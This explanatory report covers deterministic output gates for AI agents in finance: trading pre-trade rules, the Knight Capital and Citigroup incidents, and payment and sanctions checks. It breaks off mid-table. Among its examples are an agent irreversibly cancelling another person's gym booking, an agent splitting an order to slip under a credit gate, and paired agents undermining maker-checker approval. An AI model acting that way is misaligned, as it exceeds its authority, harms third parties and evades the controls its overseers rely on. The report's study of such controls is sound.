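# AI agents in finance and the shortage of deterministic output gates outside trading

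## What a deterministic output gate is

Banks, insurers and asset managers have begun to hand parts of their work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses software tools and can act without a person directing each step. A chatbot might explain an overdraft fee, while an agent could look up the account, conclude that the bank charged the fee in error and issue the refund. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which an agent takes in information, plans, acts through its tools, reviews the outcome and updates its memory. They point out that a small error early in this loop can cascade into an action with serious consequences.

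AI agents could act in many parts of a financial institution. Trading desks buy and sell securities. Lending staff decide who may borrow and on what terms. Payments teams move money between accounts, and financial-crime teams investigate alerts about possible fraud or money laundering. Client-service staff answer questions, give advice and, at an insurer, settle claims. Finance and operations staff keep the accounts, reconcile the firm's records with those of other firms and file returns with regulators. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, sees automation moving from single predictions to whole workflows like these, but expects agents to work mostly under supervision or within tight limits in the near term. An industry framework backed by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, covers agents with more freedom. According to Fintech News Singapore,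 such agents may start payments, submit trading orders, approve credit applications and make regulatory filings.

Much of the difficulty with gates comes from differences in the kind of output they must check. Software can check a payment instruction by comparing each of its few fields with a limit or a record. A recommendation to close a money-laundering investigation is a judgement output, meaning a conclusion, recommendation or text whose correctness software cannot establish by comparing fields with fixed limits.

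### The definition and its five requirements

An output gate is a set of coded rules, outside the agent's control, that tests a proposed output before it takes effect and passes, blocks or escalates it. It always gives the same result for the same input and reference data. Written as a function:

g(proposed output, reference data) → pass, block or escalate

Suppose an agent proposes to pay a supplier $60,000. The reference data hold the supplier's bank account number and a limit of $50,000 per payment. The gate blocks the payment if the account number differs from the one on file, escalates it to a person if the amount exceeds the limit, and otherwise passes it. A hard block is one that neither the agent nor the person submitting the payment can override. The gate is deterministic because the same payment, checked against the same reference data, always gets the same result. If the reference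 data include a running total for the week, a payment that would pass on Monday can fail on Tuesday because the total has changed.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, use almost the same function for agents that handle airline bookings. Their gate takes the name of the requested tool, the details of the request and the current state of the booking database, and returns "allow" or "reject". *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes a version with four results (approve, revise, block and escalate) and lists financial commitments and refund promises among the outputs that need a check before they go out.

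A gate of this kind has five requirements. The first is structured output, so that code can find the amount, currency and recipient in known places. The second is a rule that code can test using only the output and the reference data. Code can test "No payment above $50,000 without a second approver", but it can't test "Treat customers in financial difficulty fairly", at least until someone turns part of that rule into conditions on recorded facts.

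The gate also needs to intercept each proposal before it takes effect. In the airline experiment, software caught every request before it reached the booking tool, so a rejected request never changed the database. The design also needs to specify what happens if the gate itself fails. Reddy and colleagues let the request through if the gate crashed, to avoid blocking correct bookings. In a payments system, the same choice would release money whenever the check failed to run.

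The fourth requirement is reliable reference data, because a gate cannot act on a flag that is missing from the file. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, put coded gates around a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and tested the system on synthetic banking cases. One gate declined any case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9; another escalated transactions over $1 million with a risk score above 0.7. With complete files, the combined system chose the right decision in 91% of cases. When the researchers removed one or two warning flags at random and made the files less complete, accuracy fell to 39%. The gates decided only about a third of the original cases, so the model accounts for some of that fall.

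The last requirement is independence from the agent. A bank can write its policy into the agent's instructions, but then the agent both interprets the rule and reports on its own compliance. In the Santander experiment, accuracy on the complete files was 42% when the model worked from a written policy alone and 91% with gates and other external checks. That comparison favours the gates, since the researchers also used fixed rules to define the right answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a firmer, logical argument for independence by showing that if a correctly built check covers every action and contains no language model, nothing the agent writes can cause a forbidden action to run. The guarantee covers authorisation only. The agent can still propose something harmful, and an action that the rules allow can still be a mistake.

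### Controls that resemble a gate

Financial firms have several other ways to restrain an agent, and vendors and policies often use the same words for all of them.

A permission limit restricts the data, tools, accounts or amounts that an agent can reach. It reduces the possible damage but does not check each payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* argues that the biggest risk is an agent that does exactly what it is permitted to do. An agent that is allowed to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments can pay a supplier that does not exist without exceeding its permissions. A gate could catch that payment by comparing the supplier with a register that the agent cannot edit.

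A soft warning is an alert that the submitter can dismiss before proceeding. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), a design for controlling agents, "warn" records a suspicious action but lets it go ahead, while "block" prevents it. The difference matters more with agents than with people, because an agent may connect directly to the underlying system and never see the screen where the warning appears. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* cites brokerage limits that exist only as suggestions in the user interface. The commentary also describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not undo it.

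Human approval requires a named person to accept an output before it takes effect. It is not deterministic, because two people can decide the same case differently. A gate can still determine when approval is necessary. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), for instance, a hard rule escalates every payment above a threshold to a human reviewer.

A model-based checker is a second AI model that scores or vetoes the agent's output. Like a coded rule, it can sit between the agent's proposal and its effect, and it can also read free text, which coded rules mostly cannot. But Reddy and colleagues note that it is another model call, so its result may vary. Some designs, such as *ElephantBroker*, apply fixed matching rules first and send ambiguous cases to a language model, in which case only the fixed rules count as an output gate.

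Logs, alerts and sample review come after the output has taken effect. They help a firm find a bad payment and perhaps recover the money.

### Why temperature zero does not make an agent a gate

Making the agent itself deterministic might offer the same benefit. Language models generate text by assigning probabilities to possible next words and choosing among them. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, so in principle the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

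Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested this by running five models on three financial tasks at two temperatures, 16 times per combination, for 480 runs in total. The models answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, translated questions into database queries, and summarised client communications in a fixed format with a compulsory disclaimer. Outputs counted as identical only if they matched character for character. The table gives the percentage of identical outputs, first at temperature 0, then at 0.2.

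| Model | Questions on annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 87.5 / 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 / 12.5 | 12.5 / 31.3 | 12.5 / 12.5 |

Temperature zero was therefore enough for the two smallest models but not for the others. One known reason is that providers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should prefer small models for regulated work. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, especially since the test did not separate a model's size from the software that served it. With only sixteen runs, the 12.5% figure has a 95% confidence interval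 of 3.5% to 36%. The models tested are also now old.

Tests on newer models suggest that some of the inconsistency has moved from the final decision to the steps before it, where it is harder to see. In July 2026, Khatchadourian (*DFAH-Bench*, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on synthetic compliance alerts and data errors, without setting a temperature. The final decisions agreed 94–95% of the time, but the full sequence of tools, inputs and results agreed only 45–52% of the time. In one case, all three runs ended in "escalate", but two had found a record of 50 earlier cases, while the third had searched the history with a different term and found no precedent.

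Even perfect repetition would not guarantee correct behaviour. As Khatchadourian writes in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement." In the airline experiment, Reddy and colleagues ran a small model, GPT-4o mini, at temperature zero, a setting used to make output more repeatable, and it completed only 29.6% of its attempts correctly. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. Adding four gates raised the success rate to 42.0%, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

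A deterministic model's decision can also depend on details that should not matter, such as how a case is worded. When De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González reversed the order of the fields in each case and softened the language about risk, the model working from a written policy changed its decision in a third of cases, even though they used deterministic settings throughout. A coded rule that checks only the amount and the sanctions flag gives the same result however the rest of the file is worded.

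A deterministic gate can also make the same mistake every time. In the airline experiment, one gate was right all 161 times it rejected a request, and it produced nearly all of the improvement. Another was right in only 5% of its rejections, so almost all of them were false blocks, meaning correct outputs stopped by a control. The advantage of a gate is that an auditor can read the faulty rule, count its errors and correct it.

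### Hard cases

A format check is an output gate, but it tests only whether an output is in the right format, with every field filled and any required sentence in place. It will pass a wrong answer that is correctly formatted. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 agent runs and applied a format check. The check accepted every record, even those with all the calls removed, because an empty list is still a well-formed list.

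In the Santander experiment, when the model deferred a decision to a human reviewer under a written policy, 27% of its explanations carried no useful information, such as "further review is needed". The researchers added a check for minimum length and varied vocabulary, along with the other controls. The overall share of empty explanations fell to 7%, but mainly because the gates now generated many of them from templates that scored perfectly by design. About 41% of the explanations the model still wrote itself were empty.

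A fuzzy name match is a less obvious example of a deterministic gate. Sanctions screening software has to allow for different spellings, so it calculates how similar a customer's name is to each name on a list and stops the transaction if any score is above a fixed threshold, say 85 out of 100. With the same formula, list and threshold, the same name always gets the same result. An investigator usually has to determine whether a customer who scores 87 is the person on the list. The threshold sets the balance between false blocks and missed matches. A rule based on a credit or fraud score is also deterministic, but it doesn't correct errors in the score.

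A mandatory signature on a loan combines two controls, an output gate and human approval. The gate is software that refuses to release the loan until the approval field contains a valid signature. The human approval is the signatory's review. The gate cannot check whether the signatory read the file, but it can check whether the loan still matches what they approved. PYMNTS describes finance chiefs tying each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent cannot change the transaction afterwards.

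### A share order and a letter

The five requirements help explain why gates are common in trading, where market access rules mandate them, and harder to build elsewhere. For example, a gate is easier to build for an order to buy 5,000 shares than for an insurer's letter telling a customer why it has refused a claim.

| Requirement | Share order | Letter refusing a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Security, quantity, price and account in fixed fields | Mostly free text |
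| Testable rule | Order value within a limit; price close to the market | Amounts and names can be tested; whether the reasoning is right cannot |
| Interception before effect | The firm's order system, before the exchange | The mail or messaging system, before sending |
| Reliable reference data | Limits, positions and recent prices | Claim records, plus policy terms that need interpretation |
| Independence from the agent | The check runs in the order system | The check can run in the messaging system |

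Interception and independence are no harder to achieve for the letter than for the order. The insurer can partly solve the problem of structure by making the agent fill in the claim number, the amount and the policy clause before it writes anything. A gate could then confirm that the clause exists and that the amount matches the claim record. But there is no testable rule for whether the clause applies to a burst pipe in an empty house, so the content of the letter is a judgement output.

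Trading involves plenty of judgement too. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an investment process that turns information into a forecast, the forecast into a set of holdings, and the holdings into orders. This reduces all the reasoning to a few numbers. A gate can stop an order that is a hundred times too large, but it can't check whether buying the shares was a good idea, and isn't expected to.

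### Three readings of the claim

The claim that finance lacks deterministic output gates outside trading can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

There may be no gate, in which case an agent can send a letter or close an investigation without any coded rule to stop it. Checking this means examining both the agent and the systems it writes to. Reddy and colleagues found that their gates added little in a retail setting where the ordering software already refused forbidden changes. A bank's older systems may also contain gates that nobody describes as AI controls.

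A gate may exist without being mandated. A firm's managers might choose to block large refunds, for example, and could remove the block next year. The Singapore framework calls for firms to assess an agent's proposed action before it runs, which is close to the definition of a gate. But the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

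The shortage may also mean that a gate exists but does not test what matters. A regulatory return can pass every format check and still contain a wrong figure, and a suspicious-activity report can have every field complete but miss the suspicious activity. A legal mandate would help where firms have left out a check they could easily build. It would help much less where the important part of the output is a judgement, because firms could comply by checking only the easy parts.

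## The pre-trade controls that trading desks must run

US brokers have had to put their orders through output gates since July 2011, long before anyone used language models to trade. Only broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) can join a US stock exchange, so funds and private investors have to trade through a broker-dealer. By 2010, some broker-dealers were letting large customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker-dealer's identifier. In some cases nobody checked those orders before they reached the exchange, which traders called "naked" access.

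The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. No person could review orders at that speed, and the SEC required automated checks that run before an order reaches the market.

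### The US rule

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker-dealer's financial controls to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker-dealer over a credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size falls outside chosen parameters. The regulatory controls must block any order that does not meet every legal requirement that applies before entry, such as respecting a trading halt. They must also block orders for securities the customer may not trade, and keep unapproved people and accounts out of the trading systems.

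The SEC lets each firm set its own limits. The controls must be "reasonably designed", and a broker for small investors may choose different limits from a broker for high-frequency traders. The rule therefore requires a gate, but a firm can still set the threshold so high that the gate stops almost nothing.

Brokers must count all the orders a customer has entered toward the credit threshold, even if they have not yet led to trades. One firm that commented on the draft wanted to count only completed trades. The SEC refused because a program can build up exposure very quickly. It did allow brokers to discount open orders if a risk model shows that few are likely to be filled. The gate then relies on a statistical estimate, but it is still deterministic if the risk model is.

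A broker can also divide a customer's limit among exchanges. If the broker splits a $1 million limit evenly among five exchanges, each gets $200,000, and the broker cannot raise one exchange's share even if the customer leaves another's unused. This is a cautious way to handle incomplete reference data, because the check at each exchange has no data on the customer's activity at the other four and must allow for the customer using those shares in full.

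The broker-dealer must have direct and exclusive control of the checks. Before the rule, some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they were checking their own orders. A broker may now hand over specific regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer and knows the end customer better. It cannot hand over the financial checks, and it stays responsible for all the checks. The National Law Review reports that SEC staff still allow brokers to use software from independent third parties.

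Each year the broker-dealer must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes how firms periodically test their controls to support that certification.

### The EU rule

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. It specifies the controls more precisely than the US rule but, like the US rule, lets firms set the numerical limits.

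| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels an order priced outside a range for that instrument |
| Maximum order value | Blocks an order for an unusually large amount of money |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks an order for an unusually large number of shares or other units |
| Message limit | Caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations |
| Execution throttle | Switches off a strategy after a certain number of repetitions, until a designated employee restarts it |
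| Kill function | Cancels any or all orders that have not yet led to trades |

The kill function is an emergency control rather than an output gate, because it acts on orders that have already reached the market. The message limit and the throttle are gates, but they count an algorithm's actions over time. They could stop an algorithm that is stuck in a loop and sending thousands of small, sensibly priced orders, each of which would pass the checks on price and size.

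The regulation also lets a firm submit an order that a gate has blocked, but only for that specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. A hard block can therefore have an exception process, provided that the person or agent submitting the order does not control that process.

Exchanges then run their own checks on the orders they receive. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires trading venues to apply price collars and limits on order value and volume. *Pre trade controls*, from the Vienna stock exchange (Wiener Börse), describes the same checks, which the exchange applies to every order before it enters the order book, the list of open orders. An order from an algorithm can therefore go through at least two gates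 run by different organisations.

### One order through the checks

In this invented example, a fund's AI agent decides to buy 5,000 shares in a company but misreads a table and orders 50,000 at up to $41 each. The shares last traded at $40. The order is worth $2.05 million, and the fund's broker runs seven checks on it.

| Check | Broker's limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | On the approved list | On the list | Pass |
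| Security | No trading halt or restriction | None | Pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the last price | 2.5% above | Pass |
| Order size | 100,000 shares | 50,000 shares | Pass |
| Order value | $5 million | $2.05 million | Pass |
| Duplicate | No identical order in the past 10 seconds | None | Pass |
| Customer's credit | $20 million in total | $18.5 million in use; $20.55 million with this order | Block |

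The order is ten times too large, but it passes every check except the last. It fails that one only because the fund has already used most of its credit. If the fund had used $10 million instead, the order would have reached the market.

The agent might respond by splitting the order into two of 25,000 shares, worth $1.025 million each. The first takes the total to $19.525 million and passes. The second would take it to $20.55 million, so the gate blocks it. If the broker counted only completed trades, both orders could pass, because the first might still be waiting for a seller when the second arrived.

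These results are the same whether an agent or a person wrote the order. The gate compares the order's fields with limits and totals, and a person who typed an extra zero would produce the same fields. The account check depends on the sender, but it tests whether the account has permission to trade, not who or what is using it. The SEC wrote its rule for both computer malfunctions and human mistakes. The gate works without access to the agent's reasoning, so a firm can replace the model behind the agent without changing the gate.

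### Knight Capital, August 2012

The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a large US broker-dealer, lost control of its order router. No language model was involved. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the router sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 while processing 212 small customer orders. This led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares.

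*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman) traces the failure to a software update. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the router's servers, and nobody checked. The old code had once stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code, so the server kept trading. Courthouse News reported a loss of more than $460 million and a $12 million settlement with the SEC. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held a net position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy.

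Knight's executions averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have stopped them. The sign of trouble was their total number, nearly 19,000 for every customer order.

The SEC charged that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had come in. Such a check needs no judgement. If customers have asked for 10,000 shares of a company and the router has already bought 10,000, the check blocks the next order. Knight had financial risk controls, but they could not stop orders that took the whole firm over its capital threshold. It had also failed to link the account that received the trades to its automated controls on exposure.

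Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket, May 2022

The Citigroup case involved one enormous instruction instead of millions of small ones. On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units. The order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the value of the orders at each stage.

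| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked in the order system | $248 billion |
| Blocked on entry to the electronic trading system | About $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was running | $163 billion |
| Sold on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |

The order system showed hard blocks and soft warnings together in a single pop-up. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, counts 711 alerts in that pop-up. Of these, 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. The trader could see only 18 lines without scrolling. The system allowed soft warnings to be overridden unread, and the trader overrode all 646 that way.

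A second pop-up then asked for final confirmation and showed the value of what was left, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". That figure was enough to reveal the mistake, but the system left the decision to the person who had made it. An AI agent with permission to confirm its own orders would be in the same position, and the warning would help only if the agent acted on it. A hard block at even $10 billion would have stopped the basket whatever the trader or agent did next.

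Citigroup's London desk had no such block on the total value of a basket, although the New York desk had had one since May 2013. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, but a basket of 349 stocks could stay within that limit and still be worth up to $698 billion. After the incident Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million per stock. This is far better but still a poor substitute for a limit on the total, because a basket of that many stocks could still reach about $87 billion.

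The Prudential Regulation Authority also found no hard blocks on orders that were too large relative to the stock's usual daily trading volume or outside an acceptable price range. A volume check could have been useful because it adjusts to each stock. A $500 million order might be manageable for a very large company's stock and far too large for a small one's, but a fixed $2 billion limit would allow both.

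Only $1.4 billion of the shares changed hands, partly because other controls suspended 242 of the orders after they entered the electronic trading system. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that split each order into small pieces and spread them over the day, which left more time to intervene than an immediate sale would have.

Citigroup's monitoring staff did not use that time. One team was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first email at 09:31. The trader had found the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10, 14 minutes after entering the basket. By then an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and the trades cost Citigroup $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority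 (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

An earlier incident at the same firm shows that a gate can also do damage by blocking an order. In May 2018 a client wanted to move its holdings from another bank to Citigroup, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price so that the two orders cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction with no price limit. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7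 million.

The exchange's gate worked as designed, but it tested each order separately, with no rule for pairs. Citigroup's own software did not check orders against the exchange's limits in advance, and its monitoring tool did not show that the two orders belonged together. Blocking an order is safe only if the firm can cope when it isn't executed. For an AI agent that carries out linked steps, the designer has to decide what happens to the other steps when a gate stops one.

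### What the controls leave untested

Pre-trade controls mostly catch mistakes that are large compared with a firm's normal business, because those are the mistakes that threaten the broker or the market. They do not judge the merits of a trade, and they let many plain errors through. If an agent means to buy 5,000 shares and sells 5,000 instead, every field of the order may still be within its limits.

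Manipulation is harder to catch because it often depends on a pattern of orders and the reason for them. For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply could place several large sell orders, wait for other investors to lower their prices, buy from them and then cancel the sell orders. Each order might be a normal size at a normal price. Honest traders also cancel orders often, so a gate that blocked every cancellation would stop much legitimate trading. A message limit would catch only manipulators who placed and cancelled orders at a very high rate.

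Regulators therefore rely mainly on later surveillance to catch manipulation. The SEC requires brokers to send trade reports to their surveillance staff immediately, but it does not require the staff to look for manipulation immediately. Under the European Commission's regulation, software must monitor all orders and trades for signs of manipulation. It must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if part of the process is manual, and staff then investigate them. The EU requires alerts for disorderly trading within five seconds, but these also come after the event. So even in trading, the mandatory gates cover only what software can test immediately, and people review the rest later.

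### Who has to run the checks

The US rule applies to broker-dealers with access to an exchange or an alternative trading system, which is a private venue for matching buyers and sellers. It does not cover their customers, so a hedge fund, mutual fund, insurer or private investor can send an order without checking it, and the broker must check it before it reaches the market. If a customer trades directly on an alternative trading system, the broker-dealer that operates the system must run the checks.

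The EU places a similar duty on firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market. A client's orders must always go through pre-trade controls that the provider sets, and only the provider may change the limits. The provider must also examine the client's own controls before granting access. If the client uses trading software from another company, the provider must make sure the software includes equivalent checks.

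An asset manager without direct market access sends its orders to a broker, so these rules apply to it less directly. The broker's gate protects the broker's capital and the market, but it does not usually test whether a trade suits the manager's clients. Suppose a $200 million fund has promised its investors that it will never hold more than 5% of its money in one company. It holds $9 million of a company's shares, or 4.5%, and its AI agent orders another $7 million. The order would raise the holding to 8%, but it would still pass the broker's gate if the broker's limit is $10 million per order and the fund has enough credit.

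The asset manager could easily build a gate for this, since the fund's value, its holdings and the 5% limit are all numbers. Many managers may already have one, but Rule 15c3-5 does not require it. The rule also covers only securities trading on an exchange or alternative trading system, so it excludes privately negotiated derivatives and loans. The mandate that sets trading apart from the rest of finance therefore does not cover all trading, and part of the gap is inside asset management firms.

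### Research on controls for trading agents

Researchers have built many language-model agents that trade, but they have paid more attention to profits than to gates. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies, including 80 of systems that produced trades and tested the results in simulations, on historical data or in live markets. Only 47 of the 80 explicitly accounted for trading costs. The survey treats risk control, including loss limits and compliance checks, as one task an agent system can perform. In one system, TradingAgents, language-model agents with different roles choose the trades, size them and control the risk. Such a risk manager is a model-based checker, so it cannot replace the broker's coded limits.

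Zhu and Cai argue in their review that when a platform accepts orders from an agent, this shows only that the connection works, not that it is safe to use. They call for controls in proportion to an agent's authority to trade, so an agent that suggests trades to a person would need fewer controls than one that can send orders itself.

The most detailed evidence on whether agents keep to trading limits comes from *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied four agents that their own firm, Hygentra AI, sells access to, so the firm has an interest in the results. They could find no earlier evaluation that reported whether pre-trade checks and hard position limits had held. The agents completed 2,627 crypto trades between February and August 2026. About 18% involved real orders on the exchange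 Hyperliquid, and the rest were simulated at live prices.

In this design, the language model chooses the asset, the direction of the trade, a profit target and a "stop", the price at which to close a losing position. Separate software, the engine, then opens and closes the positions. Of the total amount the agents lost, 97.5% fell within the declared stops. Unlike a pre-trade control, a stop limits the loss on a trade that has already happened. The price can also jump past it.

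The study's position limit is closer to an output gate. Hygentra told each agent in its prompt to hold no more than five positions at once, and the agents obeyed in 23 of 24 runs. That is a good record for an instruction, but a working hard block would have enforced the limit in all 24. If the engine also checked the limit, the check failed at least once.

A more serious gap in the engine's controls lasted from August 13 to 25, when a configuration setting switched off the software that closed positions at their stops and profit targets. The results include trades from this outage, so some trading continued without the control. As at Knight Capital, the weak point was the software around the trading decisions. When a control is off, the safest response for an agent that can trade all night is usually to stop sending orders.

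The results also support the view that limits do not test a strategy. The most active of the four agents followed its rules about as well as the others but still lost an average of 0.043% per trade after fees. Since most of the trades were simulated and the real ones were on a crypto exchange, the study offers little evidence about how such agents would fare under a broker's checks on share orders.

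Deciding where the limits come from is a harder design question. Investment policies often contain phrases such as "moderate exposure to smaller companies", and a firm might ask a language model to turn them into numbers that a gate can use. If the model reads the policy afresh for each order, the limit could vary, even though the gate's comparison with it is deterministic. The model might set the limit at 2% of the fund in the morning and 3% in the afternoon. An order that would take a holding to 2.5% would then fail in the morning and pass in the afternoon, with no change in the policy or the fund. In Khatchadourian and Franco's tests, some models gave different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

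The objection is much weaker if the model translates the policy only once. The model could propose 2%, a risk manager could approve it, and the order system could store it as a fixed number that the agent cannot edit. The model might still misread the policy, and the gate would then apply the wrong limit to every order, but the risk manager could check that one number against the policy before trading began. Under the SEC's rule, a customer's agent could not set the broker's financial limits on its own orders, because the broker must have exclusive control of them.

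## Fixed checks in payments, sanctions screening, lending and accounting

Banks used output gates outside trading long before they had AI agents. Payment software rejects an account number with a missing digit, sanctions software stops a transfer to a listed name, and accounting software refuses an entry that doesn't balance. An agent using these systems faces the same checks as an employee. But the law rarely requires them in the way it requires a broker's checks. Some also rely on information that an agent may supply, or leave the final decision to whoever reviews a stopped case.

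### Payments

Payment software first checks the format of the instruction. In Europe and many other countries, an international account number includes two check digits. The software moves the first four characters to the end, turns each letter into a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. If the remainder is not 1, it rejects the number. Changing a single digit always changes the remainder, so this gate will stop an agent that miscopies one digit, but not one that correctly copies a fraudster's account number from a fake invoice.

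The bank compares the payment amount with the customer's balance and with any limits on single payments or daily totals, much as a broker checks an order against a customer's credit. For business payments, many systems also enforce maker-checker, in which the software holds a payment prepared from one user account until a different account approves it. The check that the accounts differ is a gate, although the approval itself is not. Agents can undermine this arrangement if a company gives one agent an account for preparing payments and another agent, built on the same language model, an account for approving them. The payment passes the gate because the accounts are different, but both agents may misread the same invoice in the same way. The company could have the software accept approvals only from accounts that belong to people, though people have also approved some very large mistaken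 payments.

Most of these checks come from the rules of payment networks, contracts with customers and banks' own policies. One exception is an EU law that since October 2025 has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a customer authorises a transfer in euros. The law lets the customer proceed after a mismatch, so an agent that pays bills on a customer's behalf faces only a warning.

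A payment can pass every check even if the customer did not want it. In the US, Regulation E governs consumers' electronic transfers, including who bears the loss from an unauthorised one. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) that giving an agent access to an account does not settle whether the customer authorised a disputed transfer. That also depends on what the customer told the agent to do, and a bank's payment software normally has no record of those instructions.

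### Sanctions screening

Sanctions prohibit banks from dealing with certain people, companies and governments. In the US, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes lists of them. According to the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, if a listed party has an interest in a payment, the bank must freeze the money in a separate account. If no listed party has an interest but the payment supports prohibited trade, the bank must refuse to process it.

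An agent could easily confuse freezing a payment with rejecting it, because the obvious response to a failed payment is to send the money back. But once a US bank has received a payment order that it must freeze, it can't cancel or amend the order without OFAC's permission. The gate's result should therefore specify whether to freeze or reject the payment, since a result of only "block" would leave the agent to work out which the law requires.

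US federal law requires banks to comply with sanctions but largely lets them choose how. According to the FFIEC, no specific regulation requires a sanctions compliance programme, although examiners regard one as sound banking practice. Banks should check transfers before executing them, but a bank with few transactions and little sanctions risk may compare names with the sanctions lists by hand.

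New York goes further by requiring the institutions it covers to maintain a filter "reasonably designed" to stop transactions that OFAC prohibits, according to the text of its rule on Justia, a legal database. Each institution's board or a senior officer must also certify compliance every year, as Morgan Lewis' *New York Mandates Economic Sanctions Compliance Program* describes. These requirements are close to the SEC's market access rule, which also uses the phrase "reasonably designed" for brokers' controls. But New York's filter "may be manual or automated", so it doesn't have to be code. In practice, a large bank has little choice but to automate the filter, because its staff could not compare every payment with thousands of names.

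#### How a fixed rule can match the wrong person

Sanctions screening software uses formulas to calculate the similarity scores it compares with its threshold. OFAC's free public *Sanctions List Search Tool* uses several formulas and lets users set the minimum score to show.

One of the formulas in OFAC's tool, Jaro-Winkler, counts the letters that two names share in roughly the same positions. It first calculates

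J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) ÷ 3

where a and b are the lengths of the names, m is the number of shared letters and t is a deduction for shared letters in a different order. It then adds a bonus if the names begin with the same letters:

score = 100 × [J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)]

where p is the number of identical letters at the start, up to four.

Suppose the sanctions list contains a man called Yuri and a woman called Maria. One customer is the listed Yuri, whose passport uses the French spelling Iouri. Another is an unrelated man called Mario.

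| Listed name | Customer's name | Shared letters | J | Identical opening letters | Score | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
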